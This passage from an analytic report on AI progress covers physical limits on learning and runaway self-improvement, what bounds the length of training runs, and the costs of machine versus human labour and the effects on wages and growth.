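where I is the information its predictions carry about the correct labels, ΔS is the change in the entropy of the weights (in units of k), and Q is the heat released in adjusting them. The right-hand side is the total entropy that learning produces. The neuron can't learn more than this, whatever the learning method.

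In the simplest case, one weight learns a one-bit label. Changing the weight suddenly wastes energy as heat, but a very slow change wastes almost none. With many patterns, a learning rule that strengthens connections between neurons that fire together never reaches the bound, however slowly it runs. *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (Goldt and Seifert, 2017) extended the bound from memorising labels to learning a rule that works on new examples.

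Like England's bound on self-replication, this limit is far too low to affect any forecast. If all 8 trillion bits in the example system's weights stored something learned, the minimum energy required would be 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Training a model for 1,000 chip-years at 700 watts per chip takes 2.2 × 10¹³ joules, about 10²¹ times as much.

The proof also assumes a single-layer network whose weights fluctuate with thermal noise and whose predicted labels don't feed back into the weights. A language model has many layers, and chip designers work hard to suppress thermal noise.

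*Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) analyses multilayer networks built as physical systems that settle into their answers. Inference in such a network can use almost no energy if it runs slowly enough, but learning always uses a few kT for each parameter. Even if the example system used 3 kT to rewrite each of its one trillion parameters after every one of 15 trillion tokens, the total would be about 190,000 joules, roughly enough to boil half a litre of water. That is 100 million times less than the training run uses.

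### Can physical limits rule out runaway growth?

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) try to derive limits on self-improvement from a data centre's power supply. They mainly define runaway growth as capability reaching infinity in finite time. When capability I grows at a rate aIᵖ, it runs away if and only if p is above 1. With a = 0.1 a year and I starting at 1, capability becomes infinite after ten years if p = 2, but grows only about 2.7-fold in that time if p = 1.

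Landauer's limit converts the power supply into a maximum number of bits erased per second, and multiplying by the capability gained per erased bit gives a cap, φ. The speed of memory and data links gives similar caps, and the lowest one applies. The result is

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ,

where Φ(I) is how much present capability speeds up further improvement.

This rules out runaway growth only if Φ(I) grows no faster than in proportion to I, that is, if p is at most 1. If Φ(I) = I², the equation still allows capability to reach infinity with a fixed power supply, and a lower cap only delays it. The result therefore depends entirely on the assumption about feedback, and people who disagree about self-improvement mostly disagree about that assumption. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, accurately describes the paper as deriving conditions under which physical limits can rule out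 such growth, though the conditions matter more than the physics.

Jafari and colleagues also treat the capability gained per erased bit as a constant and never estimate it. The example fleet's 70 megawatts could erase at most 2.4 × 10²⁸ bits a second, but without that constant we can't convert this rate into a limit on capability.

Another problem is that their measure of capability can't reach infinity, whatever p is. It depends on how far a model's error on a set of tests is above the lowest achievable error, so a model with ten times the lowest error on every test can improve by at most ln 10, or 2.3 units.

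A more convincing physical argument is that growth could level off early. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that even the best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits, that the best possible neural network may be far below what the same compute could achieve, and that training data lacks a lot of information about many subjects. An intelligence explosion might therefore stop well short of the limits of intelligence. These are reasons to expect a ceiling, but we would need to measure each factor to say how high it is.

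### Which limits could bind within decades

The usual mistake is to infer a near-term rate of progress from a distant ceiling. Lloyd's limit is about 105 doublings above an H100, if each transistor switch counts as one operation and the chip weighs about a kilogram. But conventional chips have fewer than eight doublings of efficiency left on Ho and colleagues' central estimate, so the distance to Lloyd's limit doesn't show that computing can keep improving for two centuries. People also make the opposite mistake of treating a distant limit as a current constraint. *The Shared Prosperity Internet* cites Landauer's limit as a reason why networks need radically new kinds of computing, although the transistors in current chips use thousands of times more energy than the limit requires.

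Electricity will probably be the first constraint. Epoch AI estimates that there are 20 million AI chips, which would draw about 14 gigawatts at 700 watts each. If each year total computing power grows 2.5-fold and efficiency improves by 40%, power draw grows 1.8-fold a year. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so at that rate AI chips would use a tenth of that amount by about 2032 and all of it by about 2036.

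| Limit | Room left | When current trends would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity generation | 250 times the power AI chips use now | 2036 |
| Conventional chips | 200 times the H100's efficiency | 2038 |
| Landauer's limit, with as many switches per operation as now | 16,000 times | 2051 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | 10³¹ times | about 2240 |

The trends will slow down before they reach the limits, so these dates are not forecasts. Nobody will give all of the world's electricity to AI, and chips will probably improve more slowly as they get close to the ceiling. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that power, cooling, networking and data centre construction may hold back growth well before fundamental limits do.

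Reaching the efficiency ceiling would slow growth without stopping it. Suppose the power available to AI doubles every 3.5 years, as in the example of an automated economy. While efficiency also improves by 40% a year, computing power doubles every 16 months. Once efficiency stops improving, computing power doubles every 3.5 years.

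## How to find what limits the length of a training run

Training the example system on 15 trillion tokens would take 2,000 accelerators about 58 days. Its owner has 50 times as many, so the whole fleet would finish in 28 hours if the work divided perfectly. In practice the fleet would probably need about a week, and the reinforcement learning afterwards might hardly speed up.

The 58 days is realistic. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 37 billion active parameters, took 2.79 million chip-hours to train on 14.8 trillion tokens, a figure cited in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025). On 2,000 chips, that is also 58 days.

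### One step of training

A training run repeats one step many times. Groups of chips split a batch of text, and each group uses its part to calculate how every weight should change. This list of changes is called the gradient. The groups then average their gradients and update the weights, which is also how copies of a machine pool what they learn.

The steps have to happen in order, because nobody can calculate the gradient for step 1,001 until step 1,000 has produced the weights. The length of the run is therefore

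(D / B) × t,

where D is the number of training tokens, B is the number in each batch and t is the time per step. With batches of 15 million tokens, 15 trillion tokens take a million steps. At five seconds each, that is 5 million seconds, or 58 days, and if neither number changes the run takes 58 days however many chips its owner adds.

Extra chips shorten a training run only if they reduce the number of steps, by making each batch bigger, or the time per step, by splitting each step's work among more chips. People often divide the total chip-hours by the number of chips without checking whether either would happen, which gives 28 hours for the example fleet.

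### Critical batch size

A bigger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but once the noise is small, doubling the batch doubles the computation per step and barely improves the step. The benefit of adding copies that pool their learning fades in the same way.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for this trade-off. Rearranged, it gives the number of steps S and the number of training examples E that a model needs to reach a given level of performance:

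S = S_min (1 + B_crit / B)

E = E_min (1 + B / B_crit)

S_min is the number of steps a run needs with an enormous batch, and E_min is the number of examples it needs with a tiny one. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min / S_min. At that size, the run takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples.

Suppose the critical batch size for the 58-day run is 15 million tokens, and each step still takes five seconds because the number of chips grows with the batch.

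| Batch size | Chips | Steps | Length of run | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 200 | 5.5 million | 318 days | 0.55× |
| Critical | 2,000 | 1 million | 58 days | 1× |
| 3 times critical | 6,000 | 667,000 | 39 days | 2× |
| 10 times critical | 20,000 | 550,000 | 32 days | 5.5× |
| 50 times critical | 100,000 | 510,000 | 30 days | 25.5× |

Going from 200 chips to 2,000 saves 260 days. Going from 2,000 to 100,000 saves 28.

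McCandlish and colleagues estimated the critical batch size from the noise in the gradients, and got within about a factor of ten on tasks ranging from recognising images to playing the video game Dota 2. This method has been much less accurate for language models. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical size directly and found that the noise estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude. The researchers took copies of two models saved at different points in training, trained each for another 2 billion tokens at various batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that didn't make the loss noticeably worse. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens.

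This pattern suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them as training goes on. When Merrill and colleagues did that with a one-billion-parameter model, the model needed 43% fewer steps and ended up slightly better.

Published critical batch sizes are easy to misuse because researchers define the term differently. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more examples than an efficient one. In the formula above, that is a fifth of B_crit, so two papers could report values five times apart for the same model.

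Their main result, which matters more for forecasting, is that the critical batch size barely depends on the size of the model but grows roughly as the 0.47 power of the amount of training text. Ten times as much text therefore allows batches about three times as large, but the run still needs 3.4 times as many steps. Unless each step gets faster, training on more text takes longer even for a developer with unlimited chips.

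An optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights, and a better one can raise the limit. Essential AI found that Muon wastes less data at large batch sizes than AdamW, long the standard optimizer. The company tested batches of up to 16 million tokens, but only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

### Moving data between chips

Chips can share the work of a training step in several ways. They can process different text, which requires one exchange of gradients per step. They can hold different layers of the model and pass results along, though some chips then sit idle while they wait. They can also split the multiplications within a layer, which requires exchanging results after nearly every one. In a mixture-of-experts model, different chips can hold different blocks of weights. Large runs combine these methods. For example, the Falcon-180B run used 4,096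 chips, with the text split 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the multiplications 8 ways, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

When a training step is split among more chips, each chip spends more of its time exchanging data. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled this to estimate the largest possible three-month run on H100s. Beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the chips would spend so much time waiting for data that adding more chips would be inefficient. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run in three months.

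The second limit comes from latency, the delay before even the smallest message arrives or the smallest calculation starts. A model with n layers needs at least 4n multiplications in a row for each step, two per layer on the way forward and two on the way back. If each takes at least 9 microseconds, a 100-layer model needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step. At that speed, the million steps of the example run would take one hour, so latency is far from limiting that run.

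Latency matters for much bigger models because they train on more text, which takes more steps. With 20 tokens per parameter, 120 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, the largest model that could finish training in three months has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Both limits are rough, because the feasible amount of compute depends on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. The efficiency limit changes a lot under other assumptions.

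| Assumption | Three-month runs stay efficient up to |
|---|---|
| H100s as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| The fastest links between all chips, not just within a server | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both of these | 5 × 10³¹ |
| H100s as sold, batches growing as Zhang and colleagues found | 3 × 10³⁰ |

Most developments since 2024 have raised the limits. Merrill and colleagues' batch size of 17 million tokens is about four times the one used in the latency calculation. If it also holds for much larger models, that alone would raise the latency limit about 18-fold. Nvidia's newer racks also connect 72 chips through its fastest links, compared with eight in an H100 server.

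Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest run so far had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that developers would reach the efficiency limit in around three years, but its estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year implies closer to four. On that trend, the largest runs would use around 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026, about a twentieth of the lowest limit in the table.

A run can still be short of bandwidth long before that if its owner wants it finished in days. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, simulated a 70-billion-parameter model on H100s. Splitting it across eight times as many chips cut the time per step from 2.1 seconds to 0.56, and splitting it further didn't help. If the example system had the same minimum step time, its million steps would take 6.5 days on the whole fleet. The 6.5-day figure is a guess for a mixture-of-experts model, but it's a better guess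 than 28 hours.

### Waiting for feedback

In reinforcement learning, a step also includes the time needed to attempt the tasks and score the attempts. Suppose a task takes 500,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, one attempt lasts 2.8 hours, and a thousand rounds of attempts and updates last 116 days. A thousand rounds with ten-minute tasks would take a week.

Adding chips lets the model make more attempts at once. This can help a lot, because noisy feedback from complicated tasks makes the critical batch size large. McCandlish and colleagues describe a system for playing Dota 2 that ran tens of thousands of games in parallel and used more than a million moments of play per batch. But ten thousand copies working on 2.8-hour tasks still need 2.8 hours to finish a round. Developers can save some time by starting new attempts before the old ones have finished, but the model then learns from the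 behaviour of a slightly outdated version of itself.

Training gets slower as developers train models on longer tasks, unless the models also produce tokens faster. It also slows when the task depends on slow software, such as a detailed physics simulation.

Real-world trials are even slower. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of play against itself. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, contrasts this with self-driving cars, which took decades partly because developers could test each version only as fast as safety allowed. If each of ten six-month drug trials depends on the result of the last, they can't run side by side like the laboratory experiments in the earlier example, so they take five years.

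### Running out of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projects that training sets will be as large as the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models by using more text than is most efficient for the model's size. That period has now begun, but the projection doesn't imply that progress will stop when the text runs out.

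One response to a shortage of data is to train on the same text repeatedly, but then time becomes the limit. Min trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on the same one billion tokens. The best batch size was about 260,000 tokens, far smaller than usual, probably because the noise in small batches makes it harder for the model to memorise the text. Smaller batches mean more steps in each pass through the text, and repeated passes add still more.

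Min extrapolates to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of text and gets 214 passes over the data, 340 million steps and a run of 22.6 years on only 6,144 chips. Eight times as many chips would cut that to six years. Min calls this an extreme extrapolation, and it assumes the developer insists on getting within 0.001 of the lowest achievable loss. A developer with a deadline would use larger batches and accept a slightly worse model. Still, in the small experiments, a run on 16 chips with small batches eventually beat one of the same length on 64 chips with large batches, so using every available chip can make the model worse.

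The other response is synthetic data, which models write. At the speeds estimated earlier, the example fleet could write 15 trillion tokens in two to seven days, so quantity isn't a problem. The difficulty is writing text that teaches the model something it doesn't already know. Synthetic data works well in mathematics and programming, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. A model can attempt a million problems, and the developer can train the next model on the solutions that pass. It works less well for running a company, where nobody can check a decision quickly.

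In 2026 Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told the publication Transformer that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion, because AI research depends on skills that people have never written down. These include judging which experiments are promising, running enormous computing clusters and making chips. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, recording enough data would take months and the first attempt to learn from it would fail. He expects delays like these to add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds reinforcement learning environments for AI developers, says a shortage of human experts already limits how fast it can build them.

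Tom Davidson of Forethought expects the obstacle to be overcome quickly. People learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models use (a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours), so a much more efficient learning method must be possible. Automated researchers could look for it using code and digital tasks, where feedback is fast. A system that had learned to pick up many digital skills efficiently might then need only a little real-world data.

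Davidson's example shows that efficient learning is possible, but it is very little help in estimating how long it would take to find, and evolution had already shaped human brains. Reed's argument is convincing for chipmaking but weak for programming, where computers can produce and check the data. His case depends mainly on how many times developers would have to collect data and try again. TSMC could record ten thousand people at once, so the recording needn't take long, but four failed rounds of six months each would take two years however many people took part.

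### Why developers stop runs early

Most runs end well before any of these limits would stop them. Epoch AI notes that they rarely last more than six months, because a model that took longer would be out of date by the time it came out.

Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* treats this as a choice of when to start. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can't change the chips or the algorithm during the run. Starting earlier gives more training time, while waiting gives better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, a run of length L is worth

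L × e^(−gL),

up to a constant. This is largest when L = 1/g.

When algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, the combined growth rate g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year. The best length for a training run is then 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate (its interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months). If only hardware improved, the best length would be more than three years.

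A run can be worthwhile even if its length is far from the best. By the same formula, a three-month run gets two thirds of the maximum value, so a developer worried about competitors loses fairly little by finishing early. Developers can also add chips partway through a run, which weakens the case for waiting.

Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, training time would reach the best length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs would then stop adding to the growth of training compute. If compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, its growth would slow to 3.2-fold unless developers added chips faster.

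Faster progress also shortens the best length for a training run. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, the best length would be 4.6 months. Estimates of how fast AI could improve should therefore not treat nine months as a fixed minimum time between generations.

### Naming the binding limit

To find out what limits a particular run, work through these checks:

1. Calculate the length of each stage as the number of steps times the time per step, and start with the longest stage.
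2. Calculate how long the arithmetic in one step should take at the chips' peak speed. If that is around a third to a half of the actual time, the chips are busy and the number of chips is the limit. Adding chips will help, through larger batches up to the critical size or by dividing each step more finely.
3. If the arithmetic takes much less than that, find out what the chips are waiting for. A step close to 4 × layers × 9 microseconds has hit the latency limit. If it's far longer, the cause is usually bandwidth.
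4. In reinforcement learning, compare the time for one round of attempts and scoring with the time for the update. If the attempts take longer, feedback is the limit.
5. Compare the text the run needs with the amount of different text available. If the developer has to repeat it many times, data is the limit, even if it shows up as a very large number of steps.
6. If the model would keep improving but the developer plans to stop anyway, the limit is the value of waiting for better chips and algorithms, or pressure from competitors.

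Then relax the suspected limit by half and recalculate. If the total hardly changes, something else is binding.

In the 58-day run, each five-second step needs 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, or 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in all. At peak speed, 2,000 H100s would do this arithmetic in 2.25 seconds, so the number of chips is the limit. On 100,000 chips, the arithmetic takes 0.045 seconds of a step that lasts perhaps 0.56 seconds, and bandwidth becomes the limit. If a thousand rounds of 2.8-hour tasks follow, feedback limits the whole project, and using 50 times as many chips for the first stage only shortens the total from 174 days to 122.

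## How to compare the cost of machine labour and human labour

A fair comparison of machine and human labour uses the cost of each completed piece of work, including any failed attempts and a share of the cost of training. A developer pays once to train a model and can spread that cost over as many hours of work as its chips can supply, whereas a person's years of training are spread over a single career.

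### What a person's skill costs

Economists treat education and training as investments in human capital, because people bear the cost now and earn more later. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, counts both direct spending, such as tuition, and the income that trainees give up while they learn. The investment breaks even if the extra earnings equal the costs after allowing for interest.

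Suppose a scientist spends ten years at university, paying $20,000 a year in tuition and giving up $40,000 a year in earnings. The total is $600,000, or $7.50 for each of the 80,000 hours in a career. At 5% interest, though, the scientist has to earn about $22.50 an hour more than an untrained worker to break even, because it takes 40 years to recover the money. Someone with only 20 working years left would need to earn about $31 an hour more. Becker uses this difference to explain why young people get most of the training.

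People can't sell their skills outright or use them as collateral. *Human Capital Revisited* (Becker, 1994) gives the example of Hong Kong before China took it over in 1997. Residents worried about the change could sell their local property and buy foreign shares, but engineers and managers had to emigrate to protect the value of their skills. When people retire or die, their skills are lost, and their successors have to spend the same years learning them.

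Employers have little reason to pay for training in skills that other firms can use. In a competitive market, those firms would bid up a trained worker's wage by the full value of the training, so in Becker's theory trainees pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages at first. A developer owns its model's weights, so it keeps the return on training them unless it publishes them, loses them or faces a competitor with an equally good model.

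### What an hour of machine labour costs

For a model,

cost per hour = training cost / total hours run + running cost per hour.

If training costs a billion dollars and the model runs for a billion hours, training adds $1 to the cost of each hour. At 100 tokens a second, the model produces 360,000 tokens an hour, which cost $7.20 at $20 per million output tokens. The total is $8.20 an hour, excluding the cost of any text the model reads. Since 100 tokens a second is 20 times the human reading rate, this is 41 cents for each hour of work at human speed.

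A billion hours is realistic. If each task takes 25,000 tokens of text, the example fleet writes 25 million tokens a second, as much as 250,000 of these streams. At that rate, it would finish a billion hours in 167 days. A model that ran for only a million hours before a better one replaced it would have to recover $1,000 an hour.

The training cost should include more than the final run, because dividing only that run's cost by the hours sold can make machine labour look far cheaper than it is. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 58-day run on 2,000 chips costs only $5.6 million. The rest of the billion dollars would have to be spent on a much larger model, or on experiments, failed runs, data and salaries.

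Another mistake is to add training costs to a price that already covers them. A customer who pays $20 per million tokens pays $7.20 an hour, and the developer recovers its training costs from that. A developer calculating its own costs should add the $1 an hour for training to the cost of its chips. Once the model is trained, the billion dollars is spent no matter how much the model runs, so the developer gains from selling any extra hour for more than the running cost. Competition can then push prices too low to pay for training the next model.

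List prices for AI models vary a lot. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents analyse recordings of brain activity, gives public prices for 19 models, from $0.87 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At 100 tokens a second, that is 31 cents to $10.80 an hour.

Reading can cost more than writing, because an agent usually works in many short calls to the model, each of which includes the text so far. Suppose an agent writes 360,000 tokens an hour in 360 calls of 1,000 tokens each. If each call includes 25,000 tokens of text to read, the model reads 9 million tokens an hour, which cost $45 at GPT-5.6 Sol's input price of $5 per million. With 128,000 tokens per call, reading costs $230 an hour. Developers often charge less for text that the model has recently processed, and a 90% discount would reduce these costs to $4.50 and $23.

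### The chips behind the price

Chips wear out, but obsolescence costs their owners more. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, derives the annual return that a computer has to earn:

(interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × purchase price.

Suppose an accelerator costs $30,000 including its share of the server, interest is 5% a year, and the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, so that its price falls at a continuous rate of 30% a year. The chip then has to earn 35% of its cost each year to cover interest and the price decline, which is $10,500, or $1.20 an hour. Without the price decline, it would have to earn only 17 cents an hour. Adding 10% a year for wear raises the $1.20 to about $1.54, and electricity, buildings and staff could bring it to roughly $2.

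At $2 per chip, a 16-chip instance costs $32 an hour. Dividing this by the output estimated earlier gives the hardware cost.

| Text in hand per task | Cost per million tokens written | Cost per human-speed hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | $0.70 | 1.3 cents |
| 25,000 tokens | $2.20 | 4 cents |
| 128,000 tokens | $11 | 20 cents |

The figure in the middle row is reasonably close to the market price of a similar model. *EEGAgentBench* lists Kimi K2.6, which also has a trillion parameters, at $3.41 per million output tokens. But the figures in the table apply only if every chip is busy all the time, since idle chips cost almost as much as busy ones.

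### Why doubling the chips can more than double the output

If a company doubles its staff, it has twice as many people to train. A developer that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies and also spend twice as much compute on training, which improves every copy. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* turns this into a formula using two assumptions. Running twice as many copies of a model doubles output, and developers can trade training compute for inference compute at a steady rate. If ten times as much training reduces the inference needed for the same work by a factor of 10ᶜ, then

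output ∝ I × Tᶜ,

where I is inference compute and T is training compute. Doubling both multiplies output by 2¹⁺ᶜ. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, so output would quadruple.

A developer can also use this trade-off to split its budget between training and inference. Suppose c is 1, and a model that costs $1 billion to train will need $10 billion of inference over its life. Doubling the training budget halves the inference bill, so the total falls from $11 billion to $7 billion. The cheapest plan spends about $3.2 billion on each. In general, training should cost c times as much as inference, so a developer that expects heavy use should train for longer than one that expects little.

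Developers already trade the cost of training against the cost of each answer. They can overtrain a small model, or train it on a larger model's output, to make each answer cheaper. They can also spend more on each answer instead of on training, by letting a model reason at length or taking the best of several attempts.

More training can reduce the compute needed for each task, but according to Epoch AI this trade-off usually works over only a few factors of ten. Beyond that range, output grows only in proportion to the number of chips. The formula also measures output rather than income, and a developer that writes four times as much code may have to sell it at a lower price.

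Epoch AI applies the formula to an imaginary economy in which AI makes chips and uses half of them for training. If c is 1 and the stock of chips initially grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year, the equations give an infinite number of chips after 3.1 years. This requires chips that never wear out, an economy that makes nothing else, and a trade-off that never ends. The date is meaningless, but the result is good evidence that the economics of copying can increase growth.

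### Hanson's model of cheap machine labour

Hanson, an economist, asked what would happen to growth and wages if machines could do people's jobs and their owners could build as many as they wanted. In his simplest model, the economy grows at the rate

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ),

where a is general technological progress, h is human population growth and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Labour, ordinary capital and computers have weights in production of α, β and γ. Once machines replace workers, labour's weight moves from α to γ.

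Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years. Under these assumptions, the economy grows by 4.3% a year before automation and 45% afterwards, so its doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months.

Almost all of that acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If they stopped falling, the formula would give about 4.3% after automation too, because Hanson assumes that doubling all the inputs less than doubles output. A forecast based on his model therefore depends heavily on how long computers keep getting cheaper. Binder's automated economy can grow quickly without falling prices because it can expand in proportion to its inputs.

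Wages in the model fall as fast as computer prices. A job that pays $30 an hour would pay 94 cents ten years later, possibly less than a person needs to live on. People who own part of the capital could still become much richer, because total output grows so fast. Wages could keep rising if customers insist on being served by a person. If such jobs keep labour's weight at 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

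Cheap computers may raise wages at first. In a later version of the model, computers take over jobs one at a time. The work done in each job makes work in the others more valuable, so wages rise while people still do most jobs. But computers could go from doing a quarter of jobs to three quarters in four years if people's advantage over them is three times larger in the 75th-percentile job than in the 25th-percentile one.

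Hanson also cited an extrapolation of economic history in which the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, though he called it very uncertain. That hasn't happened, which counts against the extrapolation. It doesn't test the model, though, because machines can't yet replace most workers.

### Jobs that machines can't do

A common reply to Hanson is that different kinds of work depend on one another, so the jobs machines can't do will hold back the rest. Hanson's model includes some of this dependence, but Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume much more. In their model, unlimited amounts of one task can't make up for a shortage of another, and they call the scarce tasks weak links.

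Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, a moderate value for this dependence, and all tasks are equally important. If machines do half of the tasks in unlimited quantities and people do as much of the other half as before, output only doubles. It rises tenfold if machines do 90% of tasks, and a hundredfold if they do 99%. If the displaced workers can do the remaining tasks just as well, these multiples are squared, and output rises by factors of 4, 100 and 10,000.

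Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped advancing in 1950, US private business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. They find that growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues this pattern of automation, but that incomes become infinite around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry. These figures are preliminary. To measure how many tasks were automated each year, the researchers asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a method they call "heroic".

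Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains only once machines can do the vast majority of weak-link tasks. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but predicts modest effects on growth in the medium term. The argument is strong for an economy in which people still do some essential work, but it doesn't apply once machines can do everything.

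### Comparative advantage and scarce inputs

Another reply is based on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better than people at every job, both sides can gain when people specialise in the jobs where they are least behind.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains why essential jobs would not stay reserved for people. If machines did one set of essential tasks and people did the rest, the machines' output would grow with the supply of compute while the people's stayed fixed. The economy would then gain by using some of the compute for the human tasks too. People can still find work, but employers will pay them no more than the cost of the compute that could replace them.

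If a job needs as much computing as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second, one H100 could do it for a wage of about $2 an hour. Across Carlsmith's plausible range, the wage would be between 2 cents and $200 an hour. The calculation assumes that someone has written software that does the job.

A shortage of chips could protect wages for a while. If each person does 10¹⁵ operations a second, eight billion people do 400 times as much computing as 20 million AI chips. So labour's share of income could remain high at first, even if suitable software existed today. If computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, machines would catch up in about 6.5 years, after which labour's maximum share would fall quickly. If a person's work needs only 10¹³ operations a second, machines would catch up in 18 months.

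Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages wouldn't fall below their level before automation. If they did, a group of workers could leave the automated economy, work as they used to, and produce more than they had been contributing to it. In a competitive economy, people would take advantage of that gain. The argument is about total wages, so wages in individual professions could still fall sharply. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, and Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the workers who leave have to compete with machines for something else, such as land or energy.

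Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* emphasises that possibility, using the standard production function

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ,

where L is labour, K is capital and A is technology. Suppose machines multiply the supply of labour by 1,000 and a is 0.65. With the same capital and technology, wages fall by 91%. If capital also grows 1,000-fold and a + b = 1, wages don't change. If a + b is 0.9 because land or another input is fixed, they halve, though a doubling of A would restore them.

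Economists who agree on full automation can reasonably disagree about wages. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics of advanced AI, find that full automation would greatly raise growth and lower labour's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall. Which happens depends on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change. If output rose tenfold and labour's share fell from 60% to 3%, wages would halve. If the share fell only to 12%, they would double.

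The timing of wage changes also depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually if compute is scarce, because employers automate each task only when it becomes worth the compute it uses. If compute is plentiful and software is the limit, a profession's wages can drop suddenly when a program can do the last task that still required a person.

### Are machines getting cheaper?

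*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median listed price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or nearly fourfold a year. It also reports a 600-fold drop in price between GPT-3 in 2020 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, which is a similar yearly rate. The median can fall just because companies list more small models.

Old capabilities keep getting cheaper, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running models at the frontier rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because developers released larger models that reason at greater length. If a token costs a quarter as much but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs 2.5 times as much.

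To compare machines with workers, we would want the price of a completed task of constant quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates this price from April 2025, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether it rose or fell. The central estimate is a rise, with an interval that runs from a large fall to a much larger rise. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models that offered the lowest cost for their capability, and most of the token counts were measured after the months they describe. Claims that the price of completed work is falling fourfold a year are probably based on token prices.

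Failures can make up most of the cost. If a fraction p of tasks succeed, the cost per solved task is

cost of a success + cost of a failure × (1 − p) / p.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives AI agents long tasks on a computer's command line. GPT-6 Astra costs an average of $101 on a task it solves and $664 on one it doesn't. Including the failures, the cost per solved task is $838. These figures imply a success rate of about 47%. Across all the models tested, 83% to 99% of the spending goes to tasks that the model never solves, so software that detected failing attempts early could save a lot of money.

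If a programmer costs $60 an hour, Astra is cheaper only when the task would take that person more than 14 hours. Someone also has to check which attempts worked. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 costs $19 per solved task, but a cheap model may solve only the easier ones. Averaged over all models, a task takes 94 minutes of model time and costs $48, or $31 an hour. This hourly cost is nearly four times the $8.20 calculated above, probably in large part because agents keep rereading their text.

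### Revenue and capital spending

Developers have to buy chips before they know what customers will pay for the work. At $2 per chip-hour, the example fleet costs $1.75 billion a year. With 25,000 tokens of text per task, a developer that sold all the output the fleet could produce at Kimi's list price of $3.41 per million tokens would earn $2.7 billion a year, plus whatever it charged for input. It would need to sell 65% of that output to cover the chips. Even if it sold everything, the $0.9 billion left after paying for the chips wouldn't quite repay a billion dollars of training within a year.

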